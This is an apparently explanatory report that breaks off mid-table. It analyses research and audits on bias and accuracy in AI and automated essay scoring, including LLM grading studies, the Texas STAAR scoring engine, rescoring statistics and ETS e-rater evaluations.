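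In June 2024, Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS drafted a report on how OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 13,121 argumentative essays by American students in grades 8 to 12. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, published the main figures. Using the same scoring guide, human raters gave an average of 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 6, and GPT-4o gave an average of 2.8. Human raters gave the top score to 732 essays, and GPT-4o gave it to three essays.

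Johnson and Zhang included no scored examples in the prompt. Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, gave GPT-4o a sample essay for each score and told it what percentage of essays usually get that score. On about 5,200 essays from ASAP 2.0, its average for each student group was fairly close to the human average. The two studies used different essays, so the examples may not be the only reason for this result. GPT-4o still gave no essay the top score of 6, although at the 0.61% rate stated in the prompt, about 32 of the 5,200 would have received one.

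Huang and Wilson tested different prompts on their 541 essays by third- and fourth-graders, changing nothing else. The basic prompt contained the rubric and told the model to reason step by step. The fullest prompt also told it to act as an experienced rater of essays by that age group and included five scored essays.

| Model (2025 study) | QWK, basic prompt | QWK, fullest prompt |
|---|---|---|
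| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

PEG, the scoring engine in the same study, reached 0.76.

A model that scores every essay too severely by the same amount still treats cohorts differently until someone corrects for it. A class whose teacher uses the model gets lower marks than a class with equally good essays whose teacher does not.

Uniform severity can also widen the relative gap in pass rates. In the invented exam, human scores average 2.7 for English learners and 3.1 for other students, and the pass mark is 3. Subtracting 0.9 points from every score cuts the learners' pass rate from 38.2% to 11.5% and the other students' from 54.0% to 21.2%. The learners' pass rate therefore falls from 71% of the other students' rate to 54%.

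### Race and ethnicity in blind scoring

In the ETS study, GPT-4o scored white, Black and Hispanic students about 0.9 points lower on average than human raters did. It scored Asian American students about 1.1 points lower, with an average of 3.2 compared with 4.3, so they lost roughly a fifth to a quarter of a point more than the other groups. Neither GPT-4o nor the human raters knew any student's race.

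The Hechinger Report wondered whether this had something to do with high achievement, since Asian American students were the strongest writers in the sample. The numbers fit that idea. Suppose GPT-4o's score rises by only two-thirds of a point for each human point, which is plausible for a model that almost never gives a 6. The expected average for a group with a human average of 4.3 is then:

$$2.8 + \tfrac{2}{3}\,(4.3 - 3.7) = 3.2$$

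That is the average GPT-4o gave. The extra penalty for Asian American students could therefore come entirely from GPT-4o using a narrower range of scores than human raters do. If so, a white student with a 5 from human raters would lose as many points as an Asian American student with a 5.

But squeezing scores into a narrower range should also make lower-scoring groups lose fewer points than average. The essays came from PERSUADE, where Kwako and Ormerod found that Black and Hispanic students scored about 0.3 standard deviations below white students. Black and Hispanic students should therefore have lost about 0.1 points less than white students, but the reported loss is about 0.9 points for all three groups. GPT-4o may have been slightly harsher on Black and Hispanic students than on white students with the same human score, although rounding could hide a 0.1-point difference. Comparing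 students with equal human scores would help settle this.

Burleigh and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's bias was minimal. Most of their tests can't support this conclusion, because they compare GPT-4o's scores across groups without using the human scores. The largest difference was 0.71 standard deviations, between Asian or Pacific Islander students and Black students. A difference like that would also appear if GPT-4o had accurately reflected a real difference in writing quality.

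A more useful test compared GPT-4o's average score with the human average within each group. The differences were statistically significant for every group except Asian or Pacific Islander students and American Indian or Alaskan Native students. Burleigh and colleagues dismiss these differences because all were below 0.5 standard deviations, their threshold for practical importance. That threshold is five times the usual limit of 0.1 for a group's SMD, so GPT-4o could score a group 0.3 standard deviations lower than human raters did and the group would still count as fairly treated.

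Their study has one advantage over the ETS study. Its essays were unpublished, so GPT-4o is unlikely to have been trained on them. The ETS study used PERSUADE, whose essays and scores are public, and a model trained on those scores might agree with human raters more closely on those essays than on new ones.

### First language in blind scoring

In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4o scores essays less fairly when it can infer the writer's demographics. They used 5,592 PERSUADE essays on six tasks. In separate sessions, GPT-4o guessed the writer's gender, guessed whether the writer was a native English speaker, and scored the essay.

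GPT-4o gave a definite answer about the writer's gender for only 8% of essays. It was usually right about those, and its scores showed almost no gender bias. On first language, it gave a definite answer for 99% of essays and was right about 82% of the time. Answering "native" every time would have been right more often, because 90% of the writers were native speakers. GPT-4o must have labelled at least 400 native speakers as non-native.

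After controlling for the human score, first language explained 9.3% of the variation in scoring errors among writers whose language background GPT-4o identified correctly, but no significant amount among the others. Yang and colleagues conclude that scoring errors for non-native speakers increase when the model correctly identifies them as non-native.

The comparison has a selection problem. The non-native speakers whom GPT-4o labels correctly are presumably those whose English is least like a native speaker's, and the native speakers it labels correctly are those whose English is most typical. Scoring errors will therefore tend to differ more between these two groups than between the mislabelled groups, even if GPT-4o's guess doesn't affect the score.

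The pooled result also mixes tasks, and two-thirds of the non-native speakers wrote about distance learning, the topic on which GPT-4o's scores were furthest from the human scores. The table shows the difference in average error between non-native and native speakers who were correctly labelled, calculated from the study's regression coefficients.

| Task | Non-native speakers | Difference in average error (points) |
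|---|---|---|
| Summer projects | 26 | −0.21 |
| Mandatory extracurricular activities | 60 | −0.19 |
| Cell phones at school | 32 | +0.37 |
| Grades for extracurricular activities | 37 | −0.03 |
| Community service | 32 | +0.23 |
| Distance learning | 374 | +0.24 |
| All tasks together | 561 | +0.42 |

The difference for all tasks together is larger than for any single task, so part of it must come from which tasks the non-native speakers wrote about. Some of the average errors in the regression are negative, so the errors must be signed. A positive difference therefore means that GPT-4o shifted non-native speakers' scores in one direction relative to human scores, not that it scored them less accurately. The paper doesn't specify whether the shift was up or down.

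Huang and Wilson found that all three LLMs agreed less with human raters on English learners' essays, even with the fullest prompt. QWK was 0.67 for learners and 0.74 for other students with GPT-4o, 0.54 and 0.63 with Gemini, and 0.61 and 0.71 with Claude. But the LLMs' errors were 0.21 to 0.35 points smaller for learners on the 6-to-30 scale, a difference that was not statistically significant. Agreement was probably lower because learners' scores were closer together, which lowers QWK. Unlike the LLMs, PEG made larger errors on learners' essays.

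Huang and Wilson still see a subtler bias in the LLMs, because English-learner status explained a further 0.9% to 1.6% of the variation in errors after they controlled for the human score. This effect was significant for all three LLMs but not for PEG. However, they describe this measure as an extension of one based on the size of the errors regardless of direction, so it can't show that the LLMs marked English learners down.

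*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) is a much larger study that compares learners of English with one another. It used 12,100 TOEFL essays, 1,100 from native speakers of each of 11 languages. Gayed scored them with Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight LLM from Google, after training it further on 480 human-scored essays. This puts the model somewhere between a scoring engine and an LLM that works from a prompt alone.

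The public data give only a band for each essay (low, medium or high), while the model gave scores in half-points up to 5. Among essays that human raters placed in the medium band, speakers of European languages scored 0.33 points higher than speakers of East Asian languages. The difference was 0.21 in the low band and 0.30 in the high band. The last column of the table shows how far each group's scores were above or below the average for their band.

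| First language | Share that human raters placed in the high band | Model's offset (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| German | 61% | +0.55 |
| French | 42% | +0.32 |
| Hindi | 58% | +0.29 |
| Spanish | 42% | +0.11 |
| Turkish | 36% | −0.01 |
| Italian | 28% | −0.01 |
| Telugu | 32% | −0.10 |
| Chinese | 25% | −0.23 |
| Arabic | 18% | −0.24 |
| Japanese | 17% | −0.34 |
| Korean | 23% | −0.34 |

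The number of essays from each group in the training set doesn't explain the pattern. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote 56 and 52 of the 480 essays, but their offsets have opposite signs.

Gayed suggests that the model may react to features of the writing that the rubric doesn't reward, or that the bands may be so wide that German speakers' medium essays really are better than Japanese speakers'. The table gives some support to the second explanation, because the offset tends to be higher for groups that write better (the correlation is 0.94).

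Wide bands probably don't explain the whole difference, though. If human scores within each language group follow a normal curve, European speakers' medium essays would be only about 0.1 points better on average than East Asian speakers'. Random rater error could add nearly as much again, leaving about half of the 0.33 points unexplained. A model that inferred the writer's background and pulled each essay's score towards the average for that background would produce this kind of pattern.

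The offset is large enough to change results. Among essays that human raters placed in the low band, the model gave a higher band to 52% of those by European speakers and 34% of those by East Asian speakers.

### Changing the style and keeping the content

Comparisons of real students can't fully separate how they write from what they know. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by writing the answers themselves. They answered 20 questions each in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then rewrote every answer with grammatical errors, in phrasing typical of non-native speakers, and in informal language such as "just divide by 2 and boom x = 4".

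Two open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, scored every version from 1 to 10. The prompt told them not to penalise grammar, writing style or informal language. They did so anyway in the essays, where all six penalties were statistically significant:

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical errors | −0.60 | −0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | −1.35 | −0.90 |
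| Informal language | −1.90 | −1.20 |

In programming, style made almost no difference. In mathematics, the only significant penalty was the 0.40 points Qwen deducted for non-native phrasing. Style may matter little in mathematics because an answer such as x = 4 is easy to check however the student words it. But both models gave most mathematics answers close to full marks, so they may also have been too lenient for a style penalty to show.

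The experiment depends on the rewritten essays being as good as the originals, which is hard to guarantee for an argument because slang can make a claim less precise. Jadhav and colleagues assigned one human score to each question and used it for all versions. If human raters had scored every version without knowing which was the original, the study could have shown how much of each penalty was unjustified. The study is still good evidence that telling a model to ignore style doesn't reliably work.

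Science explanations have a right answer, but students have to put it into words. *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (Feser and Tschisgale, 2026) used answers from 116 ninth-graders in Hamburg. The students had to explain why an astronaut can't hear a colleague shouting in space but can hear him faintly when their helmets touch. An expert scored each answer from 0 to 2 for physics and, separately, from 0 to 4 for vocabulary and sentence structure. Spelling and punctuation didn't count.

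GPT-4.1 gave a lower physics score than the expert in 23.0% of its attempts and a higher one in 4.5%. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 15.0% and 10.6%. Feser and Tschisgale also tested nine trained systems. For all 11 systems, answers with weaker language were more likely to get a physics score that was too low, even among answers with the same expert score. Each point lost on language multiplied the odds of a score that was too low by between 1.3 and 3.9. The effect was statistically significant for five of the 11 systems, in a small sample of students. Good language did not consistently lead to scores that were too high.

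Random error in the expert's scores could contribute, but a second expert who scored about a third of the answers agreed closely with the first, so this effect is probably small. Feser and Tschisgale suggest that imprecise wording hides evidence of understanding. If so, whether the lower score is fair depends on how much a reader should infer. An expert who knows how ninth-graders talk about sound may correctly guess what a vague sentence means, while a stricter reader could say that the student hasn't explained it.

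GPT-5-mini was released in 2025, after GPT-4o, so newer models don't automatically avoid the problem. The size of the effect could be quite different in models released in late 2026, so anyone who wants to use one for grading should repeat the test.

### Telling the model who the student is

*BAIS* summarises a study by Warr, Oster and Isaac (2023) in which ChatGPT scored identical passages of student writing with different descriptions of the student's race, social class and school. Scores were higher when the description named a race than when there was no description, but they did not differ significantly between Black and white students. When the descriptions were indirect, however, ChatGPT gave lower scores to students described as low-income or as attending public schools than to those described as affluent and attending elite private schools.

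*Racist or just biased?* (2024), a later post about this line of research, describes a first test with ChatGPT 3.5 that fits this account. The model gave higher scores to a student described as Black but lower scores to one who had "attended an inner-city school".

Warr and colleagues interpret this as implicit racial bias that persists despite the developer's safeguards against open discrimination. The safeguards may well explain why the two race labels had similar effects. But income and school type are also direct signs of social class, so the model could be biased by class without any link to race. An experiment that described Black and white students at both kinds of school could separate racial bias from class bias.

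*Racist or just biased?* describes another test, in which the researchers changed only the kind of music a student liked. Scores were higher when the student liked classical music than when the student liked rap. The researchers first took this as evidence of racism, then acknowledged that their earlier findings might have predisposed them to see it that way.

Warr and colleagues also found that scores depended on the order of the requests, as if ChatGPT were adjusting to the user's apparent preferences. A teacher could therefore get different scores by grading a whole class in one conversation than by starting a new conversation for each student.

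Giving newer models demographic information about students has sometimes raised scores. In *Fairness vs. Overcorrection* (2026), a conference poster, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 scored writing by 652 adolescents. The models received the writing alone, with demographic information, with a rubric, or with both. Demographic information raised scores for several groups, including transgender and LGBQ+ students. Some of the socioeconomic and religious information was simulated, so those results show how a label affects the models' scores, not how the models score real students from those groups.

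The rubric lowered scores, which the poster presents as greater consistency, but a lower average doesn't by itself mean more consistent scoring. The poster also reports that the two effects offset each other when the models received both inputs. This wouldn't necessarily make the scores fair. For example, a description might add 0.3 points for transgender students while the rubric takes 0.3 points off everyone. Transgender students would then get their original scores and everyone else would score 0.3 points lower, so the gap created by the description would remain.

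Few teachers would type a student's race into a prompt, but many school databases and learning platforms already hold detailed information about students, according to a Hechinger Report article on a Stanford study of AI feedback. If a grading tool automatically adds those records to its prompt, the scoring may not be blind even when the teacher pastes in only an essay.

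## What have audits of automated exam scoring found?

Texas is a useful test case because the state has published results by student group and school districts have challenged tens of thousands of scores. Its STAAR reading exams cover grades 3 to 8 and the high-school courses English I and English II. In spring 2024, students wrote 9.7 million responses on these exams, and about 72% of the scores came from an automated scoring engine alone.

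### How Texas divides the work

Each exam had two short questions and an essay. A rater can give an essay up to 3 points for ideas and organisation and up to 2 for language conventions. The state adds two raters' scores together, so the maximum essay score is 10.

The engine's maker, Cambium Assessment, describes the system in the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. Before the exam, Cambium trains the engine separately for each question, using responses and human scores from field tests in 2022 or 2023. During the exam, human raters score a random tenth of the new responses. A few days after testing ends, Cambium retrains the engine on some of these human-scored responses, then has it rescore all the responses.

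The engine that produces the final STAAR scores is retrained on student work from the same spring. State officials stress that it does not "learn" from one response to the next, as Menchaca reports in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (2026), and that may be true while it is scoring.

The retraining responses were not typical of the whole state. They came from the first wave of test-takers, and two raters had agreed on most of them. The English II essay had only 2,515 such responses, and Cambium used 70% of them to train the engine. If English learners wrote the same share of these responses as of the wider random sample, the engine was trained on about 380 of their essays.

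For essays, Cambium trains one model to predict the first rater's score and another to predict the second rater's. It then combines their probabilities. For a total of 2 points, for example:

$$P(\text{total}=2) = P_1(0)\,P_2(2) + P_1(1)\,P_2(1) + P_1(2)\,P_2(0)$$

The engine gives the essay the most probable total. Suppose each model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a score of 1 and 0.5 to a score of 2 for ideas. The total then has a 0.25 probability of being 2, 0.5 of being 3 and 0.25 of being 4, so the engine gives a 3. Even if the models have predicted the raters perfectly, two people will reach a total of 3 only half the time.

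Some responses then go to human raters, who don't see the engine's score and whose own score is final. The state's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (Texas Education Agency, 2023) sets a minimum of 25%. In spring 2024 the share was slightly higher:

| Reason for human scoring | Short answers | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Random check | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| Condition code | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| Low confidence | 16.3% | 16.5% |
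| Total | 27.8% | 29.2% |

A separate model produces the confidence value by estimating how likely the engine's score is to match a human one. The system sends the tenth of responses with the lowest confidence to people. The original and retrained engines each flag a tenth, but the two sets only partly overlap, so together they flag about 16% of responses.

The flagged responses are harder to score. On short answers flagged as low-confidence, the engine matched the human score 72.5% of the time, compared with 87.1% in the random sample. Human raters also agreed with each other less often on the flagged answers.

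Condition codes mark responses that are unusual or that the state considers unscorable. Some codes send the response to an expert, for example when it contains many words that were not in the training data. Others produce an automatic zero that no human rater checks. An essay gets an automatic zero if it has eight words or fewer, if at least 80% of it matches the reading passage or the instructions, or if it is mainly in Spanish. About 10% of all essays and almost 16% of third-graders' essays received an automatic zero.

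### Did the engine agree with the raters?

On short answers, the engine agreed with the final human score slightly better than two human raters agreed with each other. The engine matched the final score on 87.1% of responses in the random sample, while the two raters gave the same score on 84.8%. Average quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a measure of agreement, was 0.86 for the engine and 0.82 for the raters.

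Essay scores had a QWK of 0.81 to 0.92, depending on the grade and whether the score was for ideas or conventions. The state's minimum is 0.70. But the engine's ideas score, on a scale from 0 to 6, exactly matched the human raters' score on only 49% to 59% of essays and was at least two points off on 7% to 13%.

Much of this is ordinary disagreement about writing. For every essay, each of the engine's models agreed with a rater a little better than two raters agreed with each other on a single rater's 0-to-3 scale for ideas. That may not reassure a student whose score would change with a different reader, but human scoring has the same problem.

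The random sample includes responses that Cambium used for training, about an eighth of the essays and a quarter of the short answers, so it is not a completely independent test. The effect on the results is probably small. Agreement on essays was no higher in the full sample than among the essays Cambium had kept out of training, although human raters also found those essays easier to agree on.

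### Results by student group

The study reports results for girls, boys, Black, Latino and white students, students from low-income families, and "emergent bilingual" students, the Texas term for English learners. The first two columns of figures below show each group's average SMD across the eight essays. A positive number means the engine gave higher scores than humans did. This reverses the signs in the study, where the machine score is subtracted from the human score.

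| Group | SMD, conventions | SMD, ideas | Essays missing from the comparison (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls | 0.00 | +0.04 | 7% |
| Boys | −0.01 | +0.03 | 12% |
| Black students | −0.01 | +0.03 | 13% |
| Latino students | 0.00 | +0.03 | 11% |
| White students | −0.03 | +0.02 | 6% |
| Low-income students | 0.00 | +0.03 | 12% |
| English learners | +0.01 | +0.04 | 14% |

On average, the engine didn't score any group meaningfully lower than human raters did, and it scored English learners slightly higher. These averages are precise because they're based on thousands of essays from each group.

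Averages over eight essays can hide problems with one of them. On the third-grade essay, the engine scored white students 0.15 standard deviations lower on conventions than human raters did, and English learners 0.08 lower. In English I, it scored them 0.13 and 0.04 lower, respectively.

These differences seem to arise because the engine gives too few high scores. Human raters gave full marks for conventions to 16% of the third-grade essays, compared with 9% for the engine. In English I, the figures were 26% and 20%. Like shrinkage towards the mean, this lowers the scores of the group with more strong writers by a larger amount.

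The state reports that every question met its limit of 0.15 on the standardized mean difference (SMD) for every group. Under the stricter limit of 0.10 that ETS mentions for groups, both of those essays would fail for white students. One of the third-grade short questions would fail for all seven groups, because the engine scored them too high by 0.11 to 0.15.

One question, the two-point question in English II, failed the state's test of exact agreement for boys and for English learners. The engine matched the human score on 77.8% of English learners' answers, while two human raters matched each other on 83.6%.

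The study doesn't compare students with the same human score, so good essays by English learners could still be getting lower marks than equally good ones by other students. It also has no results for Asian American students, Native American students or students with disabilities, and it doesn't divide English learners by first language. The study excludes the Spanish version of the exam because human raters score all of it.

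Before introducing the engine, Texas ran a study in which it rescored spring 2023 responses and examined five groups defined by gender and by race or ethnicity, according to ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*. English learners were not among the groups. Texas does not appear to have published an equivalent of the 2024 study for 2025 or 2026, though the engine is retrained for new questions each year.

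### The essays that nobody compared

The last column of the table estimates how many essays are missing from these comparisons. Cambium excluded every response with a condition code, and essays with an automatic zero had no human score to compare anyway. The study doesn't report which groups the missing essays came from.

The study lists how many responses to each question in the random sample came from each group. English learners contributed 76,898 answers to the eight two-point reading questions but 65,831 essays, 14% fewer. White students contributed 80,139 answers and 75,216 essays, 6% fewer. Since the same students took both parts of the exam and the state sampled a tenth of the responses to each, most of the shortfall in essays must come from condition codes, chiefly automatic zeros.

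English learners' essays were therefore more than twice as likely as white students' to be excluded from the comparison. Many of the zeros are probably right, because a human rater can hardly give credit for eight words. The rule on copying is more doubtful. A student still learning English may borrow much of a passage's wording but add a few sentences of real argument, which a human rater might credit. Texas could check by sending a few thousand automatic zeros to human raters and reporting the results by group.

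### Did the engine cause the zeros?

A rise in zero scores first made districts suspicious. *STAAR test scores are low as we all knew they would be*, from the teachers' union Texas AFT, reports that about eight in ten English II essays got zero in autumn 2023, when the engine was new. In spring 2023, when people scored everything, about a quarter did. State officials replied that many students who take the autumn exam are retaking it after falling short.

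The 2024 study supports the state on this point. About 9% of English II essays received an automatic zero that spring, and the engine gave zero for ideas to 21% of the rest in the random sample. Together, these zeros amount to about 28% of essays, close to the figure under human scoring a year earlier. An engine harsh enough to raise the share of zeros from a quarter to four-fifths should have produced a much higher figure.

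Superintendents complained again after the spring 2024 results. NBC DFW quoted the Dallas superintendent as saying that 45% to 50% of students were getting zeros, depending on the grade. But in the random sample, human raters gave zeros for ideas more often than the engine did on all eight essays. On the fifth-grade essay, human raters gave zeros to 47% of students, compared with 38% for the engine. Replacing the engine with people would probably have produced more zeros, at least among essays that the automatic rules didn't catch.

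Pass rates are less informative. Texas Education Agency (2024) slides show that the share of students reaching the lowest passing level in English I fell from 71% in 2023 to 67% in 2024, while the share at the highest level rose from 14% to 17%. But the students and questions changed along with the scoring. The state also adjusts for differences in difficulty between years, and if that adjustment treats harshly scored essay questions as difficult ones, it could hide the fact that an engine scores every essay harshly.

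### What the rescoring figures show

Districts and parents can ask for a human rater to rescore a response. The number of requests on the reading exams has risen sharply:

| Spring exam | Requests | Scores raised | Share raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | not reported | not reported |
| 2025 | 21,620 | about 6,200 by late July | about 28% |
| 2026 | 64,489 | more than 13,300 | about 21% |

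The 2025 count of raised scores comes from *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (The Dallas Morning News, 2025), published while reviews were still under way. The article also reports that Dallas alone asked for reviews of more than 4,600 answers in 2024, more than the statewide total of 2,758. The two figures must be counts of different things, perhaps because a request can cover several answers or because Dallas included other exams.

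Texas districts choose which responses to send for rescoring, and they naturally choose those that look under-scored. The rules also allow a score to rise or stay the same but never to fall, so the results count only disagreements in the student's favour. The 21% figure therefore does not show that 21% of all Texas scores are too low.

The 21% rate of raised scores among responses that districts picked for rescoring is not evidence that the engine is harsh, because chance alone could produce a similar rate. In the 2024 random sample, the engine and human raters gave different ideas scores to 41% to 51% of essays. If half of those differences favour the student, rescoring randomly chosen essays would raise the ideas score of a fifth to a quarter of them. The rate may have fallen from 28% because districts have become less selective as they send more responses.

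Of the scores raised after a rescoring request in 2026, the scoring engine had originally given 58% and people 42%. If the engine still decides about 72% of scores, as it did in 2024, human scores were raised disproportionately often. This doesn't show that the engine scores better, because people score the borderline responses, on which a second reader is more likely to disagree. The state's published totals also don't separate unsuccessful requests by who scored the response first.

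San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports the much smaller figure that the state prefers, which is that scores changed on fewer than 0.5% of open-ended reading responses. Like the larger percentage, this isn't an error rate, because almost all of those responses were never reviewed. The random sample is far better evidence than either percentage, since nobody chose which responses to include and scores could differ in either direction.

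In 2025, about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted for rescoring came back with higher scores. Dallas submitted roughly 450, of which 85% went up, and in nearly 40% of cases the rise was at least 4 points out of 10. In 2024, the scoring engine's score for ideas had differed from human raters' by two or more points on only 7% of third-grade essays. Districts' careful selection of which tests to submit could account for some of the rise, but probably not for a statewide rate of 70%. Something seems to have gone wrong with the third-grade essay question, although the figures don't show whether the original scores were too low or the new ones too high.

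In 2026, no third-grader in Texas received full marks on the essay, according to *TEA releases STAAR results for grades 3-8* from ATPE, a teachers' association. If human raters scored their usual quarter of the responses, they gave no full marks either, so the scoring engine can't be the whole explanation. The task, the rubric or the raters' training may have made full marks unattainable.

### The 27,200 other corrections

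In September 2026, Texas announced that about 27,200 students would receive extra credit on the reading exams. These corrections are separate from the 13,300, as Menchaca explained in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* (2026). The credit was for "text entry" questions, on which students type a number, word or phrase and which the engine doesn't score. Subject experts found the missing credit in an annual review of more than 1.6 million exams, of which 1.7% gained points.

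The larger of the year's two corrections was unrelated to automated essay scoring. It also reached students more fairly, because the state reviewed everyone's answers instead of waiting for districts to complain. Five districts and nine schools received better ratings as a result.

### Who can afford a second opinion?

A rescoring request costs $50 unless the score goes up. In 2025, scores rose on 35% of the 5,420 tests that Dallas submitted. At $50 each, the other 3,500 or so would cost about $176,000. At the 2026 success rate, a district would pay about $190 in fees for each score raised.

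Alpine, a West Texas district of about 900 students, sent a sample of 79 tests for rescoring in 2025, and 37% received higher scores, about the same share as in Dallas. A small district can evidently find under-scored work, but it needs money and someone with time to read the essays. Ben Jones, principal of a Dallas high school where most students come from low-income families, told The Dallas Morning News that parents there were unlikely to risk $50 on a rescore.

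The district sent 59 tests from his school for rescoring, and 22 came back with higher scores. The changes moved seven students from failing an English exam to passing it, and some of them no longer had to take remedial English. Rescoring can also change school ratings. Arlington submitted 4,370 rescoring requests in 2025 that were not reflected in its first ratings, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, and six of its schools later went up a letter grade on appeal.

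Because a review can't lower a score, requesting reviews raises a district's average even if the original scores were fair. Two schools whose students write equally well can end up with different ratings because only one district paid for rescoring. The appeals system therefore creates a difference between cohorts that the scoring engine may not have produced. None of the published totals break requests down by district wealth, so the size of this effect is unknown.

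Texas has removed part of the problem by automatically rescoring the essay of any student within one point of the next performance level, a practice that began in December 2025 (Texas Education Agency, 2026). People do the rescoring, according to an earlier notice, *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. A 2025 law makes the practice compulsory from the 2027–28 school year, when a new exam replaces STAAR. Schools won't pay for the rescoring, according to the Texas Education Agency's *House Bill 8 Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

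This protects students who just missed a level, whatever their district can afford. It would not have helped a third-grader whose essay was scored 4 points too low and who fell 3 points short of passing, and someone would still have to notice the error and ask for the score to be checked.

### The state's defence

Texas argues that having people score everything would require four to five times as many raters, cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and delay results. The added cost is about $5 to $6 for each of the 3.2 million students who took the reading exams in spring 2026. That is a serious expense for a state, but not obviously unreasonable for a test that affects graduation and school ratings.

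The stronger part of the defence is that human scores vary too. In 2025, a state official told Alpine's superintendent that the changes reflected "the inherent variability in evaluating writing" and had occurred with both human and machine scores. The 2024 agreement figures support this for most questions.

A Texas court took a similar view in July 2025, when it ruled against districts that had sued over the ratings. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring can show whether a human and the machine agreed, but not necessarily which of them was right. The court relied partly on testimony for the state from Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who sits on a committee that advises Texas on testing. Ho said the evidence pointed to a real decline in achievement rather than a fault in the scoring.

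Brister's point applies to the state's study, since it too relies on agreement with human raters. Both sides would learn more from sending disputed essays to several experts who haven't seen either of the earlier scores.

### The e-rater audits

ETS had found larger differences between groups years before Texas adopted its engine. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, compared e-rater with human raters on the TOEFL and the GRE by gender, ethnicity and country. Scores were very similar for most groups, but e-rater gave test-takers from mainland China higher scores than human raters did, and it gave African American test-takers on the GRE lower ones.

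The Texas study, which puts all English learners in one group, could not have found a difference between speakers of different languages.

Ramineni and Williamson (2018), also at ETS, looked for causes in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*. They concluded that human raters seemed to follow conditional rules, whereas e-rater adds up weighted features. For example, a rater might refuse to give more than a 3 to a fluent essay that never answers the question, while a formula like this keeps adding points for fluency. If so, a group difference may come from how the features are combined into a score, and adjusting the weights won't necessarily remove it.

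ETS responded by limiting how much e-rater could affect a reported score. On the version of the GRE that Ramineni and Williamson studied, e-rater was used only to check the human score, and if the two scores differed enough, the essay went to another person. They report that this prevented harm to test-takers' results. But ETS also gave up most of the savings that attract a state like Texas, because a person still read every essay.

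### Errors that group averages miss

Automated scoring can also fail for technical reasons unrelated to a group's style of writing. In 2025 the Massachusetts education department told NBC10 Boston that an automated system run by its contractor, Cognia, had given wrong scores to about 1,400 essays on the state's MCAS exams. A teacher in Lowell had noticed that some third-graders' scores didn't match their essays. The department blamed a temporary technical problem and said the scores had since been corrected.

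A fault like this could seriously affect one class without being noticeable in a statewide average. If 20 essays in one school each lost 3 points out of 10, the average for a group of 50,000 students would move by about a thousandth of a point. Auditors would need to check results by school and by scoring date to find the fault, and a teacher who reads the essays may still find it sooner.

New Hampshire, another Cambium customer, went back to human raters for its 2024 writing tests. Gibson (2024), in *NH is pausing its use of AI to grade standardized test essays*, describes the change as temporary and reports that it brought the first full year of human scoring in at least five years. A state that does this could also have the engine score the same essays in the background, then compare human and engine scores for every student instead of a tenth of them.

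### Who checked, and who could check them?

The organisations responsible for the scores also produced most of this evidence.

| Audit | Who ran it | What they published | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas study, 2024 | Cambium, for the state | Agreement and average differences for seven groups | Scores at equal human scores, and automatic zeros by group |
| Texas rescoring, 2024 to 2026 | The state, at districts' request | Requests and scores raised | Errors in responses that nobody sent |
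| E-rater studies, 2012 and 2018 | ETS researchers | Differences by gender, ethnicity and country | The GRE essays behind the differences |
| Massachusetts error, 2025 | The state and its contractor, after a teacher's query | Number of essays affected | The detailed cause |

The same team at Cambium trains, deploys and evaluates the engines, according to its leader's biography on ASU+GSV Summit's *Sue Lottridge* page. That team has the data and the expertise, and its Texas report includes unflattering results, such as QWK values as low as 0.38 on low-confidence essays. But the team also chose the 0.15 limit and the groups, and decided to leave out responses with condition codes. Each of those choices affects what the audit can find.

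Outsiders can recalculate the averages in the Texas report and, as with the missing essays, sometimes learn things that it doesn't discuss. They can't test the engine on their own essays or compare its scores for equally good work by different groups. Texas could make that comparison possible without releasing any essays if it published a table for each essay question and group showing how many students received each combination of human and engine scores. For ideas, which are scored from 0 to 6, each table would contain 49 numbers.

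## What is known about the scoring tools teachers use in class?

Cambium could compare its Texas engine with human raters on thousands of essays from each student group, but a teacher who uses a scoring tool on a class's homework has about 30 essays and usually no second score to compare with the tool's.

With most of these tools, such as the American essay-marking product CoGrader, the teacher uploads the students' work and a rubric, a language model proposes a score and comments, and the teacher accepts or edits them before students see anything. Some tools, such as MI Write, use a scoring engine instead of a language model. Many teachers have no special tool. Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* reports that teachers in England rely mainly on general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. Teachers who mark this way write their own prompts, so the same model may score two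 classes in the same school under different instructions.

### How many teachers mark with AI?

Marking is one of the less common uses of AI in schools. Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026) covers 545 American teachers, and the National Education Union's *State of education* covers more than 9,000 in English state schools. Government Technology's *Third of teachers say AI has not reduced their hours* reports a YouGov survey of 1,033 UK teachers, and Education International's *Using Artificial Intelligence* summarises TALIS, the OECD's international survey of teachers. In three of the four surveys, only AI users were asked about marking, so the last column shows their answers as a share of all teachers.

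| Survey | Date | Use AI for work | Mark with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Ipsos) | April–May 2026 | 62% | 9% |
| England (National Education Union) | February 2026 | 76% | 7% |
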